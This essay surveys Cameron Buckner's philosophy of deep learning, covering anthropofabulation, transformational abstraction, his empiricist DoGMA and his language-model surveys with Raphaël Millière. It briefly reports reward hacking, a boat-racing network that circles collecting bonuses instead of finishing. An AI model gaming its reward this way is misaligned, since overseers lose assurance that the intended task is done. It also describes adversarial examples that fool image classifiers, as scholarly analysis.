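# Cameron Buckner's influence on the philosophy of deep learning

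## Buckner's three main ideas about minds and machines

Cameron Buckner is a philosopher at the University of Florida who works on animal cognition and artificial intelligence. He began writing about deep neural networks, the technology behind most current AI, when few other philosophers did. This work belongs to the philosophy of deep learning, which studies what such networks can do, represent and explain, and draws mainly on the philosophy of mind and of science.

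Buckner has degrees in computer science and philosophy from Texas Tech University and a doctorate in philosophy from Indiana University, completed in 2011 (Buckner 2024). In 2008, he, Mathias Niepert and Colin Allen published a paper on building a structured map of concepts from experts' feedback. They used answer set programming, in which a programmer writes logical rules and a solver finds the conclusions that satisfy them. His early work in AI did not involve neural networks. He then turned to animal minds. At the University of Houston, where he worked from 2011 to 2024, he co-wrote an experimental study of whether ravens understand what an unseen competitor can see. His first major paper on deep learning appeared in 2018. Philosophers had argued a good deal about the small neural networks of the 1980s and 1990s, but Buckner complained in a 2019 survey article that philosophers had been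 "largely silent" on deep ones.

A deep neural network is a program made of many layers of simple, connected units. Each unit adds up signals from the layer below, counting some connections more heavily than others, and passes a result to the layer above. Training, rather than a programmer, sets the strength of each connection. The network produces an answer, and a procedure measures the error and adjusts every connection slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Older networks usually had no more than three layers, while deep ones have from five to hundreds. Much of Buckner's early argument concerns convolutional networks, which engineers use mainly for images. His later work also discusses language models, which are deep networks that predict the next piece of text.

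Such networks bear on an old dispute about where knowledge comes from. Empiricists hold that abstract knowledge comes mostly from experience, through general faculties, while nativists hold that it needs inborn knowledge specific to a subject. Hardly anyone now defends a pure version of either view. In *From Deep Learning to Rational Machines*, Buckner (2023) follows the philosophers Stephen Laurence and Eric Margolis in treating the dispute as a matter of degree, about how many inborn resources a mind has and how specialised they are. A prey detector that responds only to flies and controls only the tongue is highly specialised, while a memory that can store any experience is general. Deep learning lets researchers build a system with few specialised resources and see how much it learns.

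### Anthropofabulation

The earliest of Buckner's three ideas came out of a dispute among psychologists over whether chimpanzees have a theory of mind, the capacity to represent what others see, want or believe. Chimpanzees had shown some success at responding to what others could see in competitive tasks, but had largely failed in cooperative ones. Josep Call and Michael Tomasello counted the success as a limited theory of mind. Derek Penn and Daniel Povinelli did not, because they thought a real theory of mind requires explicit reasoning about mental states across very different situations. Further experiments only deepened the disagreement.

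In 2013 Buckner argued in *Morgan's Canon, Meet Hume's Dictum* that the two sides were using the term differently. He also found the sceptics' standard odd, since Povinelli had conceded that people seldom reason in the required way in everyday dealings. Buckner calls this mistake anthropofabulation. It combines semantic anthropocentrism, which defines a vague mental term by the human case, with an exaggerated idea of how well humans perform. The result is a standard that most people would not meet most of the time. He finds the same pattern in debates about memory, where sceptics require animals to consciously replay past events, although human remembering is largely reconstruction and often invents details.

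As a remedy, he proposes David Hume's rule that an explanation of a mental operation common to people and animals must apply to both. In practice, this means being equally sceptical of both and testing them under comparable conditions. Some studies had tested children on a caregiver's lap but chimpanzees with strangers behind Plexiglas. Buckner accepts that a demanding definition can suit researchers studying what is unique to humans, and that animals may still fail a fair test. He objects to treating the demanding definition as the only genuine one.

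Six years later, Buckner applied the argument to machines in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences*. Critics such as the psychologists Gary Marcus and Brenden Lake had listed ways in which deep networks fall short of people. Buckner took three of these and asked whether the critics had assessed human performance correctly.

The first alleged shortfall is that deep learning needs far more data than people do. Image networks typically learned from ImageNet, a collection of 14 million labelled pictures. AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, learned from 160,000 recorded games and then played over 100 million against itself, whereas Lee could not have played more than 50,000 in his lifetime. Critics add that people can learn a new handwritten character from a single example. Buckner replies that we undercount the examples humans learn from. An infant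 who plays with a new toy for ten minutes sees it from many angles, and the brain later replays experiences during sleep, sometimes in new combinations. Recordings from rats show them mentally exploring maze routes they never ran. He estimates that the infant's experience with the toy should count as tens of thousands of examples. An adult who learns a new handwritten character at a glance has also had years of practice with other characters.

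That estimate is rough. Buckner cites a rate of 10 to 12 images a second for human vision, which yields 6,000 to 7,200 views in ten minutes, so the rest of the count has to come from replay. Successive views of one toy are also very similar, so a learner may gain less from them than from views of the same number of different toys. Still, the reply shows that "one example" is the wrong figure for humans and that nobody had worked out the right one.

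The second charge concerns adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to fool a network. In the best-known case, a network labelled a photograph as a panda with 57.7% confidence, then labelled it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence after a change too slight for people to notice. Critics concluded that networks do not learn the categories people learn. Buckner has two answers. The first draws on work by Zhenglong Zhou and Chaz Firestone, who showed people seemingly meaningless images that networks classify with confidence. When forced to choose from a list of labels, people could often guess the network's choice. Perhaps, then, the network's label describes what the image looks like, and the network has no way to add that it is really something else. The second answer draws on work by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues, who found that networks may be responding to features that people cannot detect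 but that do predict the right label in natural images. On that account, the network detects different features from the ones we do but is not making a mistake. Both answers can be right, for different images, but only the first makes networks look more human.

Critics also call networks black boxes. Buckner responds by separating the causes of a decision from its justification. Researchers at Google had altered pictures until particular units in an image network responded strongly, and got weird hybrids such as "pig-snails". When Carlos Ponce and colleagues applied a similar method to neurons in a live monkey, the results were just as strange. Justifications are easier to produce. Upol Ehsan and colleagues built a system that gave human-sounding reasons for a network's moves in the video game Frogger, and people found them satisfying although they had no causal link to the moves. Social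 psychology suggests that people often explain their own actions in much the same way. So opacity does not obviously distinguish networks from humans. It is still a practical problem for someone who needs to know the true cause of a machine's decision, even if a human could not have supplied one either.

The revised version of the paper, *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?* (Buckner 2021), adds a fourth criticism, reward hacking, which means earning the training signal without doing the intended task. For example, one network playing a boat-racing game learned to circle endlessly, collecting bonuses, and never finished the race. Buckner answers that humans are notorious reward hackers too. He cautions that rebutting these criticisms does not prove that networks think as people do, and he sets aside language, causal reasoning, the composition of new ideas and transfer to very different tasks.

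### Transformational abstraction

In *Empiricism without Magic* (2018), Buckner sought to explain why deep networks succeed where earlier ones struggled by turning to an old problem about triangles. Every triangle anyone has seen has a particular shape, with or without a right angle, with equal or unequal sides. The general idea of a triangle must cover them all, and John Locke wrote in 1690 that it must be "all and none of these at once". George Berkeley ridiculed the idea of a mental picture with contradictory features. He and David Hume proposed instead that we reason with one particular triangle and let it stand for the rest. But then the thinker must already know which of its features matter and which examples fairly represent the class. Hume attributed that skill to "a kind of magical faculty in the soul".

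Buckner thinks one mechanism can get from examples to a category and back. In this mechanism, which he calls transformational abstraction, the network repeatedly re-encodes its input so that relevant features stand out and irrelevant variation drops away. In pictures, this irrelevant variation, which engineers call nuisance variation, includes position, size and angle of view. For example, the same chair can look quite different from the front and from behind.

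A convolutional network does this with three operations. A single row of pixels, where 0 is dark and 1 is light, is enough to illustrate them.

Convolution applies the same small filter at every position. Suppose the filter subtracts the value of the current pixel from that of the next. On the row 0011111 it gives 010000, where the 1 marks the change from dark to light. Rectification then sets negative values to zero. This row produces none, but a change from light to dark would give −1, which rectification would remove, so the two steps together detect only dark-to-light edges. Pooling then takes the results in small groups and keeps the largest value in each. With groups of two, three rows give the following results.

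| Pixel row | After filter and rectification | After pooling in pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0011111 | 010000 | 100 |
| 0111111 | 100000 | 100 |
| 0001111 | 001000 | 010 |

The edges in the top two rows are one pixel apart, but the rows are identical after pooling. The edge in the bottom row is also one pixel from the edge in the top row, but it falls into the next pair, so the result is different. One layer therefore tolerates only some small shifts. Adding layers increases this tolerance. If another layer takes the larger of the first two pooled values, all three rows give 1. In a real network, there are more filters between the pooling steps, so later layers can combine edges into angles and angles into figures. In the cases Buckner discusses, networks learn their filters in training, mostly from images that people had labelled.

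The filter also has only two connection strengths to learn, which it uses six times, whereas a layer that connected each of the seven pixels to each of the six outputs would have 42. Buckner cites a textbook calculation that a filter is roughly 60,000 times more efficient for edge detection in a full-sized image. This efficiency matters to his argument, which concerns what a network of practical size can learn. Mathematicians have proved that a three-layer network with unlimited units can approximate any continuous function, so greater depth is not needed for that in principle.

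He therefore defines abstraction as a matter of degree. For a given set of classification tasks, one way of encoding things is more abstract than another if it better tolerates the nuisance variation that makes those tasks difficult. Locke's general triangle can then be a region in a space of encoded features rather than a picture. Triangles of every shape lie close together in that region, and squares lie outside it.

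Some of the evidence comes from image recognition. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had once used chairs as an example of what AI could not recognise, but by 2018 various convolutional networks labelled chairs in a standard set of cluttered photographs with 50 to 70% accuracy. Other evidence comes from the game of Go. With its search through future moves switched off, AlphaGo still won 85% of its games against Pachi, a strong program that simulated more than 100,000 games each turn. Without that search, AlphaGo relied on pattern recognition by convolutional networks, although they received the board in symbolic form.

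Going from a category back to an example is harder. Two different pixel rows produced the same pooled result, 100, so that result alone doesn't determine which row to restore. Networks that generate images have to fill such gaps with a likely guess, and by 2015 researchers had built one that could draw new chairs from many angles. Buckner takes this as the beginning of an answer to Hume's puzzle about where suitable examples come from. He leaves open whether a convolutional network could learn the most abstract properties, such as number or logical validity, without further components.

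Brains may not work this way. Convolution and pooling were inspired by two kinds of cell in the visual cortex of cats, but later anatomical work has not confirmed the difference in wiring that the original account assumed. Adversarial examples add to the doubt. Buckner therefore claims only a looser resemblance, an idea he takes from the philosopher Catherine Stinson. On this view, brains and networks may differ in detail but share a generic mechanism, here an alternation between operations that detect features and operations that tolerate variation. Some psychologists think present evidence does not support even this claim. Error Statistics' blog post *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026) reports that Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues argue that the evidence for human-like object recognition in networks is remarkably weak. A University of Houston news release (2018)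 presented the paper's conclusion as support for the view that human knowledge comes from experience, but the paper gives stronger support to the narrower claim that a system without inborn concepts of chairs or triangles can learn to classify them.

### The new empiricist DoGMA

Buckner's 2023 book extends his argument from classification to the rest of thinking. *Imagination is a Powerful Deceiver* (Words and Objects, 2025), a commentary on the book, identifies two main claims in it. The first is that suitable deep networks can explain a wide range of human and animal faculties, and the second is that these networks fit what historical empiricists said about the mind. Buckner calls his position the new empiricist DoGMA, from "domain-general modular architecture". He rules out inborn ideas and instead proposes a set of general faculties that together extract specialised knowledge from experience.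 Each faculty is modelled by a network module with its own wiring or learning method. He chose the pun on "dogma" to warn empiricists to keep the view only as long as the evidence supports it.

Buckner gives each faculty a chapter and a philosopher.

| Faculty | Philosopher | Networks discussed |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | John Locke | Convolutional networks |
| Memory | Ibn Sina | Networks that store and reuse past episodes |
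| Imagination | David Hume | Networks that generate new images |
| Attention | William James | Transformers, the design behind most language models |
| Sympathy | Sophie de Grouchy | Early attempts to model social and moral thinking |

Buckner acknowledges that the pairings are partly a narrative device, since he could have surveyed a dozen empiricists on each faculty. No single system combined all five faculties when he wrote. Most networks added one or two, and he expected problems once a system had to divide resources among several and determine which one controls behaviour. The DoGMA is therefore more a research programme than a description of existing machines.

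Its main philosophical aim is to answer a common nativist charge, that deep learning is behaviourism revived. Behaviourism dominated American psychology in the first half of the twentieth century. It explained behaviour by learned associations and, in its radical form, refused to theorise about inner mental states. Most psychologists think Noam Chomsky's work on language showed how little this could explain. If deep learning rests on the same assumptions, it should fail for the same reasons. Marcus expressed the charge using the formula cognition = f(a, r, k, e), where *a* is algorithms, *r* is formats of representation, *k* is innate knowledge and *e* is experience. According to Marcus, a Lockean empiricist sets *k* and *r* to zero, minimises *a* and leaves everything else to experience.

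Buckner replies that this describes hardly any actual empiricist. When Locke compared the newborn mind to a blank slate, he meant that it had no ideas yet, and he assumed inborn powers to remember, compare and combine them. Hume relied just as freely on imagination. The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn accused Hume of "cheating" here, but the accusation holds only if empiricists must reject inborn faculties as well as inborn ideas. Even the behaviourists had to assume reflexes, needs and biases of attention before any learning could start. In Marcus's formula, *k* stays close to zero under the DoGMA, but *a* can be rich. Hume held that simple ideas copy sensory impressions. Buckner accordingly revises this principle to say that the mind's simple concepts derive from systematic, general-purpose *transformations* of those impressions. Filtering and pooling are such transformations,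 and they can do far more than link a stimulus to a response.

The reply is persuasive as history, and it does separate deep learning from behaviourism. It is less clear how much it leaves for empiricists and nativists to disagree about. In a 2017 debate, Marcus pointed out that convolutional networks have built-in knowledge that an object stays the same object when it moves across the image. Buckner answers that this bias is general, because it helps with any data that has the right mathematical pattern, including sound and Go boards, and that it assumes far less than an inborn geometry would. That seems right for convolution. But whether a bias counts as general depends on how one counts subjects, and some nativists now propose only a handful of inborn concepts, such as object, number and cause, which are also very general. Buckner concedes that in such cases one referee's "slightly nativist"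 could be another's "mostly empiricist".

The two camps still differ in what they would build. Richard Evans, a researcher at DeepMind, wants to supplement networks with formal axioms he derives from Immanuel Kant, and Marcus recommends hybrids of networks and hand-written rules. Buckner wants engineers to add another general faculty and let networks learn specialised knowledge through training.

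## Surveys of deep learning and language models, alone and with Raphaël Millière

Newcomers to a field often start with a survey, and they tend to adopt its author's questions and vocabulary and follow the author's suggestions for further reading, especially when there are few alternatives. Philosophers had written very little about deep learning when Buckner published his first survey of it in 2019. He has since co-written three more surveys with Raphaël Millière, a philosopher now at Oxford. He and James Garson also revised the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* entry on connectionism, the study of neural networks as models of the mind.

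### The 2019 guide

Buckner (2019) called *Deep Learning* an "opinionated guidebook" for philosophers. Most of it concerns convolutional networks. He gives three explanations of why they work so well, and thinks all three may be right. One is that later layers build complex features out of simple ones, as the visual cortex seems to do. Another, close to his idea of transformational abstraction, is that the network's design builds in useful assumptions, such as that a feature can appear anywhere in an image. The third comes from mathematical work by Guido Montúfar and colleagues on how intricate a boundary a network can draw between categories.

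Montúfar's group compares a layer to a fold in a sheet of paper. Folding lays different regions of the sheet on top of one another, so whatever the next layer does to one region, it does to all of them. Suppose a network takes a single input between 0 and 1, and its first layer doubles the input up to 0.5 and then brings the result back down at the same rate, so that 0.3 and 0.7 both give 0.6. The graph of this layer has two straight pieces. Adding a second identical layer gives four pieces, and a third gives eight. Each layer needs only two rectifying units, so ten layers with 20 units in total give 1,024 pieces, whereas 20 units in a single layer could give at most 21.

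This shows how a deep network can draw far more intricate boundaries than a shallow one of the same size, but not why training finds boundaries that also work for new pictures. *Deep Learning* cites experiments in which deep networks memorised large sets of pictures with random labels, where there was nothing general to learn. Engineers therefore use methods that discourage memorising, such as dropout, which switches off some units from time to time during training so that the network can't rely too heavily on any one clue.

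Buckner also lists limits of deep learning. Most networks needed huge sets of labelled examples. Systems that learned from rewards had succeeded mainly in games, where the score is a clear reward. Convolutional networks handle changes of position or rotation efficiently, but have no special advantage when the lighting changes or something hides part of an object. Nobody had a settled explanation of adversarial examples. Scientists were relying on opaque networks to diagnose cancer and simulate protein folding, without clear rules for when to trust the results.

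The article ends with ten questions, which Buckner assigns to different branches of philosophy. He asks philosophers of mind whether deep learning supports empiricism. Philosophers of cognitive science and perception get questions about reward, memory, attention and adversarial examples. He asks philosophers of science whether networks explain the visual cortex and whether opaque networks can explain anything. The remaining questions concern how machines should justify their decisions, which jobs they should take over, and who is liable when a self-driving car hits a pedestrian.

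Buckner took up several of these himself, and empiricism, memory and attention are major themes of his 2023 book. None of the ten is about language, though, so the list was little help to philosophers in the debate that followed the 2020 release of GPT-3, the first widely known large language model.

### The 2024 preprints

*A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part I*, a joint survey from January 2024, connects language models to older debates (Millière and Buckner 2024). It starts from Blockhead, a machine imagined by the philosopher Ned Block in 1981 that holds intelligent conversations by looking up a prepared reply to anything a person might say. Most philosophers deny that such a machine would be intelligent. Language models might be doing something similar, since they are trained on much of the internet and can memorise a great deal of it. Millière and Buckner treat this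 suspicion as a null hypothesis, a default assumption that evidence has to overturn. They take the approach from comparative psychology, where researchers try to rule out simple explanations such as reflexes before crediting an animal with anything more.

One of the older debates concerns compositionality, the principle that the meaning of a sentence depends on the meanings of its parts and how they fit together. In 1988, Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "Jerry loves Paul" also understands "Paul loves Jerry". In their view, neural networks either cannot account for such links or can do so only by implementing a system of symbols and rules, which would then be the real explanation. Researchers have tested networks on artificial languages. In one test, a network must turn commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions, including combinations absent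 from its training data. Early results were poor, but by 2024 many transformers had good or perfect scores on such tests. Millière and Buckner see this as tentative evidence that networks may not need built-in rules. They add that test scores can't show whether a network has developed its own symbol system.

Buckner and Millière separate two nativist claims about language acquisition. The stronger one is that no amount of text could teach grammar to a learner without inborn grammatical knowledge, and fluent language models count strongly against it. The weaker one is that children hear too little speech to learn grammar without such knowledge. Large models don't refute this claim, because they are trained on vastly more words than any child hears. Models trained on less text provide a better test. In a competition called BabyLM, researchers trained models on a small set of texts that included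 children's books and speech addressed to children. On a standard test of syntax, the winning models beat models trained on trillions of words.

The grounding problem concerns how words connect to things in the world. Millière and Buckner distinguish skill with relations between words, such as paraphrase and inference, from the ability to apply words to things. Language models clearly have considerable skill with relations between words. One proposal for how they could also apply words to things is that a model's words refer because it learned them from a community whose words already do. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Millière add that training on human ratings gives models a standard outside the text, since raters can penalise false statements.

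Part I also discusses whether language models have world models, which are internal representations of how things are and how things behave. The behavioural evidence was thin. In one experiment, GPT-4 had to write small text games about everyday tasks, such as building a campfire. It produced a working game in 28% of cases, and in 57% when it could use error messages to correct itself.

The companion paper, *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models, Part II* (Millière and Buckner, May 2024), presents stronger evidence. It deals mainly with causal intervention, which means changing a network's internal state to see whether its behaviour depends on what that state encodes. The best-known case is Othello-GPT, a transformer that learned the board game Othello from lists of moves alone. Researchers could read the position of the pieces from its internal activity. They then altered that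 activity as if one square had changed, and the network's next moves suited the altered board.

The rest of Part II covers systems that go beyond text. Some models that combine text and images often confuse which colour belongs to which object. Transformers trained to write captions do much better than those trained only to match captions with pictures, which suggests that the transformer design is not to blame. Millière and Buckner treat this as a warning against inferring a general limit from one kind of failure. They also discuss modular "agents", which add components such as memory and planning to a language model. They deny that these systems are fully autonomous, since their behaviour still traces back to a human instruction.

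On consciousness, Millière and Buckner follow a 2023 review by Patrick Butlin and colleagues that derives a checklist from scientific theories. According to one theory, information becomes conscious when it passes through a narrow bottleneck and then spreads to the rest of the system. A transformer's main channel is equally wide throughout, so it seems to lack the bottleneck, although some of its components compress information. Millière and Buckner conclude that no existing system is a strong candidate for consciousness, but that engineers could probably build most of the features on the checklist.

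### What changed by 2026

Millière and Buckner followed the preprints with *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026). It appeared in *Philosophy Compass*, which had also published the 2019 survey.

| Topic | 2024 preprints | 2026 article |
|---|---|---|
| Compositionality | Many transformers do well on the tests | They recombine known words well in familiar structures, but results for new structures are in dispute |
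| Language acquisition | Models challenge the strong nativist claim but not the weaker one about children | Same verdict |
| World models | Othello-GPT provides tentative evidence | Othello-GPT meets a minimal definition but may lack one coherent model of the game |
| Belief and reasoning | No separate sections | One section each, with verdicts that depend on definitions and disputed evidence |
| Consciousness | No strong candidate | Same verdict |

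New experiments made several verdicts more cautious. Later work on Othello-GPT suggested that it relies on a "bag of heuristics", many local and sometimes conflicting rules, rather than one consistent way of tracking the board. In 2023, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni reported a network that combined words as systematically as people do, but critics then found that it failed on trivial variations of what it had learned. Other results favoured the networks. Some failures on compositionality tests turned out to come from quirks of the tests, and researchers traced circuits inside transformers that store a value and retrieve it later, much as a program uses a variable.

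The section on reasoning discusses models that write out intermediate steps before they answer. Writing the steps lets them solve problems they couldn't solve in one pass, but the steps may not explain the answer. In some experiments, models trained on invalid or nonsensical steps did better than models trained on sensible ones. Whether this counts as reasoning depends partly on the definition. The case for language models is weak if reasoning requires a thinker to *take* the premises as support for the conclusion, but stronger if it requires only general procedures that work the same way on any subject. Some of the evidence of failure is old, however, such as a 2023 paper's trick question about whether a kilogram of metal is heavier than a kilogram of feathers.

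The 2026 article also lacks sections on two topics from Parts I and II. In Part I, Millière and Buckner asked whether language models could add to human culture by explaining their discoveries. In Part II, they complained that companies kept their best models secret, which prevented outside researchers from repeating experiments or intervening on the models.

### The redescription fallacy

In Part I, Millière and Buckner named a common argument against neural networks the "Redescription Fallacy". A critic points out that a language model only does statistics, or only predicts the next token (a word or part of a word), and concludes that it can't model some mental capacity. By the same reasoning, a piano could not produce harmony because it is only hammers striking strings, and a brain could not think because it is only neurons firing. The argument also needs the premise that nothing fitting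 the low-level description could have the capacity.

In 2026, Millière and Buckner challenge a narrower inference, from how developers train a model to what the trained model can do. They object that critics who draw it overlook the later training that teaches a model to follow instructions, and that they confuse the goal that shaped a system with a full description of what it does. The second objection matters more, because a critic could avoid the first by discussing only models without the later training, and even models with it still produce text one token at a time. Alex Grzankowski and colleagues support the second objection by comparing training with natural selection, which favours whatever helps organisms reproduce but has produced animals that can reason.

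The bare argument is invalid, but some sceptics supply the missing premise. Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that language models learn only from the form of language, that meaning is a relation between expressions and what speakers intend to communicate, and that nobody could learn this relation from form alone. The last premise may be false, but an argument that includes it does more than redescribe the model. A model's design can also settle some questions before anyone tests it, since mathematicians can prove that certain kinds of transformer cannot solve certain problems.

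Exposing the fallacy is also not evidence that a model can reason. Blockhead is only a lookup table, and that deflationary description of it is complete and decisive. Researchers have to look at how a language model works inside to find out whether it is different.

### Why erasing information is a better test than decoding it

Researchers often study a model with a probe, a simple classifier that they train to read some property from the model's internal activity. A successful probe shows that the information is there, but the model may not use it. Millière and Buckner compare probing to throwing block letters that spell a word into a pond. Someone with the right equipment might work out the word from the ripples, but that would not mean the pond represents the word.

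For evidence of use, the 2026 survey cites *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022), in which Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues tested BERT, an older language model that fills in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. BERT had to choose the right form of a hidden verb. In "The boy that holds the keys ___ to the movies", for example, it succeeds if it gives "goes" a higher probability than "go". The verb has to agree with "boy", although "keys" is closer.

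At each of its 12 layers, BERT encodes every word as a list of 768 numbers, *r*. The researchers trained a probe to find a direction, θ, along which singular and plural words differ. They then removed the part of *r* that lies along that direction:

*r*′ = *r* − (θ·*r* / θ·θ) θ

The dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the results. Suppose the lists have two numbers instead of 768, a singular noun is (3, 2), its plural is (−3, 2) and θ is (1, 0). After the removal, both nouns are (0, 2), so nothing distinguishes singular from plural, but the second number, which may encode something else, is unchanged. One removal was not enough for BERT, so the researchers trained a new probe on what remained and repeated the procedure until they could no longer recover the information with a probe of this kind.

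BERT's accuracy on the agreement task then fell. Erasing number information at the noun did harm only up to the eighth layer, while erasing it at the hidden verb did harm only after the ninth, which fits the idea that the information travels from the noun to the verb. BERT encodes number differently for nouns and verbs. To check whether they had simply damaged the model, the researchers also erased the verb directions from a noun, or the noun directions from a hidden verb, and performance hardly changed.

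The same experiment shows how decoding alone can mislead. A probe could read a noun's number almost perfectly at every layer, but erasing that information in the last few layers did not harm agreement, so BERT no longer needed it for this task. A researcher who used only the probe would have seen no difference between these layers and the early ones, where the noun's number affected the verb.

However, BERT's grasp of agreement depends more than people's does on the particular words in a sentence. Lasri, Seminck and colleagues (2022), in *Subject Verb Agreement Error Patterns in Meaningless Sentences*, gave BERT and human volunteers grammatical but meaningless sentences. Both made more agreement errors than with meaningful sentences, and the increase was larger for BERT.

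Millière and Buckner also call an internal state a representation only if the model uses it and it can be wrong. To be wrong, the state must be supposed to indicate something, and they think a model's training history could determine what that is. Given such a standard, they propose a further test. If a model wrongly chooses a plural verb for a singular subject, researchers can check whether its internal state encodes "plural", and then whether changing the state to "singular" corrects the verb.

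The BERT experiment is a small but direct counterexample to the redescription argument. BERT learned to fill in missing words, and it does so partly by tracking grammatical number. "It only predicts words" is therefore an incomplete description of BERT, even though tracking number is far from reasoning.

Machine learning researchers developed these methods, and the underlying account of causation comes from the philosopher James Woodward. In their surveys, Buckner and Millière explain the experiments to philosophers and connect them to theories of representation. They also wrote a chapter on the subject, "Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks", which Routledge published in 2026 in a collection edited by Gualtiero Piccinini.

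### Reach and shared credit

Ladyman and Nefdt use Part I as a textbook in *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, quoting its definition of next-token prediction. Their main argument, which does not depend on Part I, is that language models are good scientific models of some aspects of language because they capture patterns in what is possible or likely, even if they don't reveal the mechanisms behind them. When Ladyman and Nefdt discuss causal interventions, they quote a paper that Millière wrote alone.

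A citation count would give this borrowed definition the same weight as an article built around the surveys' arguments. It would also be little help in determining whether readers were interested in the surveys' ideas or needed an introduction to language models at a time of intense interest. For joint work, it cannot separate Buckner's influence from Millière's.

Millière is the first author of all three joint surveys and of the chapter, and the 2026 article does not state who wrote which parts. The works the surveys cite offer some clues. Part I draws on Buckner's work in comparative psychology for its null hypothesis, and Part II warns against anthropofabulation by name. The 2026 article uses none of the names for Buckner's three main ideas, and its references include neither his 2018 article on abstraction nor his 2023 book. They list eight works that Millière wrote alone or with others,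 and three by Buckner. Buckner's three are the 2019 survey, which the article recommends as a philosophical introduction to neural networks, a paper on the minimum requirements for inference, and a theory of what gives a representation its content.

Newcomers who start with the 2026 article will learn how to weigh evidence about language models, but they will need other sources for Buckner's theory of abstraction and his case for empiricism. In 2024, he and Millière had a short book under contract. The 2026 article cites their chapter but no joint book.

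## How other authors use and criticise Buckner's terms

The spread of Buckner's three main ideas depends more on his other work and the authors who take it up than on the surveys. Some of these authors build on one of his ideas or argue against it at length, which shows that it affected their thinking. Others only list him among their references, which shows little more than that they know of his work. Mentions by co-authors and former students are weaker evidence of influence, because they would be likely to mention him anyway.

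### Transformational abstraction

Wyse (2019), an early adopter from outside philosophy, looks for the mechanisms behind five traits associated with creativity in *Mechanisms of Artistic Creativity in Deep Learning Neural Networks*. For abstraction, Wyse quotes Buckner's account, under the slightly altered name "transformation abstraction", and applies it to the artist Tom White's Perception Engine. In this system, a program draws with curved lines and blobs. An image network scores the drawing for a chosen category, such as hammerhead shark, and the program keeps changing the drawing to raise the score. The finished picture has enough of the right structure for the network to classify it as a shark, but lacks most of what makes a shark look like a shark in a photograph.

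Networks with different designs tend to give White's pictures the same label. He made one picture by raising its score for "tick" on four networks, and it scored higher than real photographs of ticks. This case is useful for Buckner because White went from a category back to an example, which is the direction Buckner found harder to explain. It also helps that the result doesn't depend on the quirks of one network. It is less clear that the networks have learned what a tick looks like. They trained on the same photographs, so they could rely on the same misleading clues, and a drawing that outscores real ticks may just show that classifiers are easy to fool.

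Duede (2023) gives the most detailed criticism in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, which asks whether the parts of a trained network stand for parts of the thing it models. In a simple formula that predicts weight from height and age, nearly every term stands for something. A lattice gas is a method physicists have used to simulate fluids, in which points on a flat grid follow simple rules. It reproduces the large-scale flow of a real fluid, although most details of the grid correspond to nothing in the fluid. Duede thinks deep networks are more like the lattice gas. Their inputs and outputs stand for things in the world, but nobody has given good reason to think that most of the units in between do.

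One argument for the opposite view is that each layer builds more complex concepts out of simpler ones. Duede quotes Buckner, who wrote that abstract concepts are "hierarchically composed all the way down" to pixels, by way of shapes, angles and lines. Duede replies that a network composes functions, meaning only that each layer works on the output of the one before, and that it doesn't follow that the network composes meanings. If each layer represents the previous layer, the last one represents earlier layers rather than the world, much as a photograph of a painting of an orchard is a picture of the painting. Some information about the world may survive, but adversarial examples suggest that networks do not reliably preserve it.

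This objection weakens Buckner's illustration more than his definition. He defines abstraction by how well an encoding tolerates nuisance variation, and a layer's encoding can tolerate it even if no one can say what each unit stands for. Duede accepts that networks have representations in this weaker, functional sense. But Buckner also wants a region in a space of features to play the role of Locke's general idea of a triangle, which has to be about triangles. To show that the region is about triangles, he needs causal interventions like the BERT experiment. These can answer Duede for particular features, such as grammatical number, but Duede's standard requires interpreting a large share of the network.

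Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, reads Buckner more cautiously, as taking no position on whether single units store the abstractions or whether these match human concepts. Many machine learning researchers believe that networks learn human concepts, and some think that single units store them. Freiesleben sets two conditions for saying that part of a network represents a concept. The part must become active when instances of the concept appear, and removing or changing it must disrupt what the network does with the concept. Single units often meet neither condition. Networks probably learn some human concepts and some that no human uses.

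This is a fair reading of Buckner's definition, because a region of feature space can involve many units. But lines, angles and shapes are human concepts, so the passage Duede quotes goes further than Freiesleben allows. Readers can disagree about what Buckner claimed partly because his examples are more specific than his theory.

His account has also drawn an objection that the philosopher Edmund Husserl raised against earlier empiricists. A thinker who tries to get the idea of red by comparing red things must compare their colour rather than their size or shape, and so seems to need the idea already. A network that trains on labelled pictures avoids this circularity because people have chosen the labels. Buckner's definition reflects this dependence on people's labels, because it measures abstraction relative to a set of classification tasks. A full defence of empiricism would still have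 to explain where a mind without a teacher gets its tasks.

Other mentions of Buckner are less significant. *From Frege to chatGPT* (Russin, Williams and colleagues, 2024) cites three of his works in support of the possibility that deep networks will affect the dispute over nativism. The review is about compositionality and emphasises two methods for getting networks to combine familiar parts in new ways: choosing a design that favours this, and training the network on many related tasks so that it learns how to learn.

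Giunti and Garavaglia (2026), in *From the Transformer to a Formal Semantics of Coordinated Transformations*, list Buckner's 2018 article and the 2026 survey among eight works on concepts and representation, but they address a different question, how to describe a network's operations once someone has assigned meanings to its numbers. Their central term, "transforming concept", refers to an operation, such as multiplication by a learned matrix, whose effect on the numbers is matched with an effect on the properties those numbers stand for. The term sounds like Buckner's, but it has a different meaning and is not borrowed from him.

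Nothing in these five papers suggests that their authors worked or studied with Buckner, so interest in transformational abstraction extends beyond his collaborators and students. However, only Wyse applies the idea, and only Duede argues against it in detail.

### Adversarial examples and unfamiliar patterns

Buckner had earlier suggested that a network may not be making a mistake when it misclassifies an adversarial example, and in 2020 he extended this suggestion to the philosophy of science. It relies on the work of Ilyas's group, who slightly changed pictures until a network misclassified them, for example by calling a dog a cat. They then trained a new network on the changed pictures, using the first network's wrong labels. The labels looked mistaken to humans, but the new network did far better than chance on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. The slight changes must therefore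 have contained patterns that also occur in real pictures of the labelled things.

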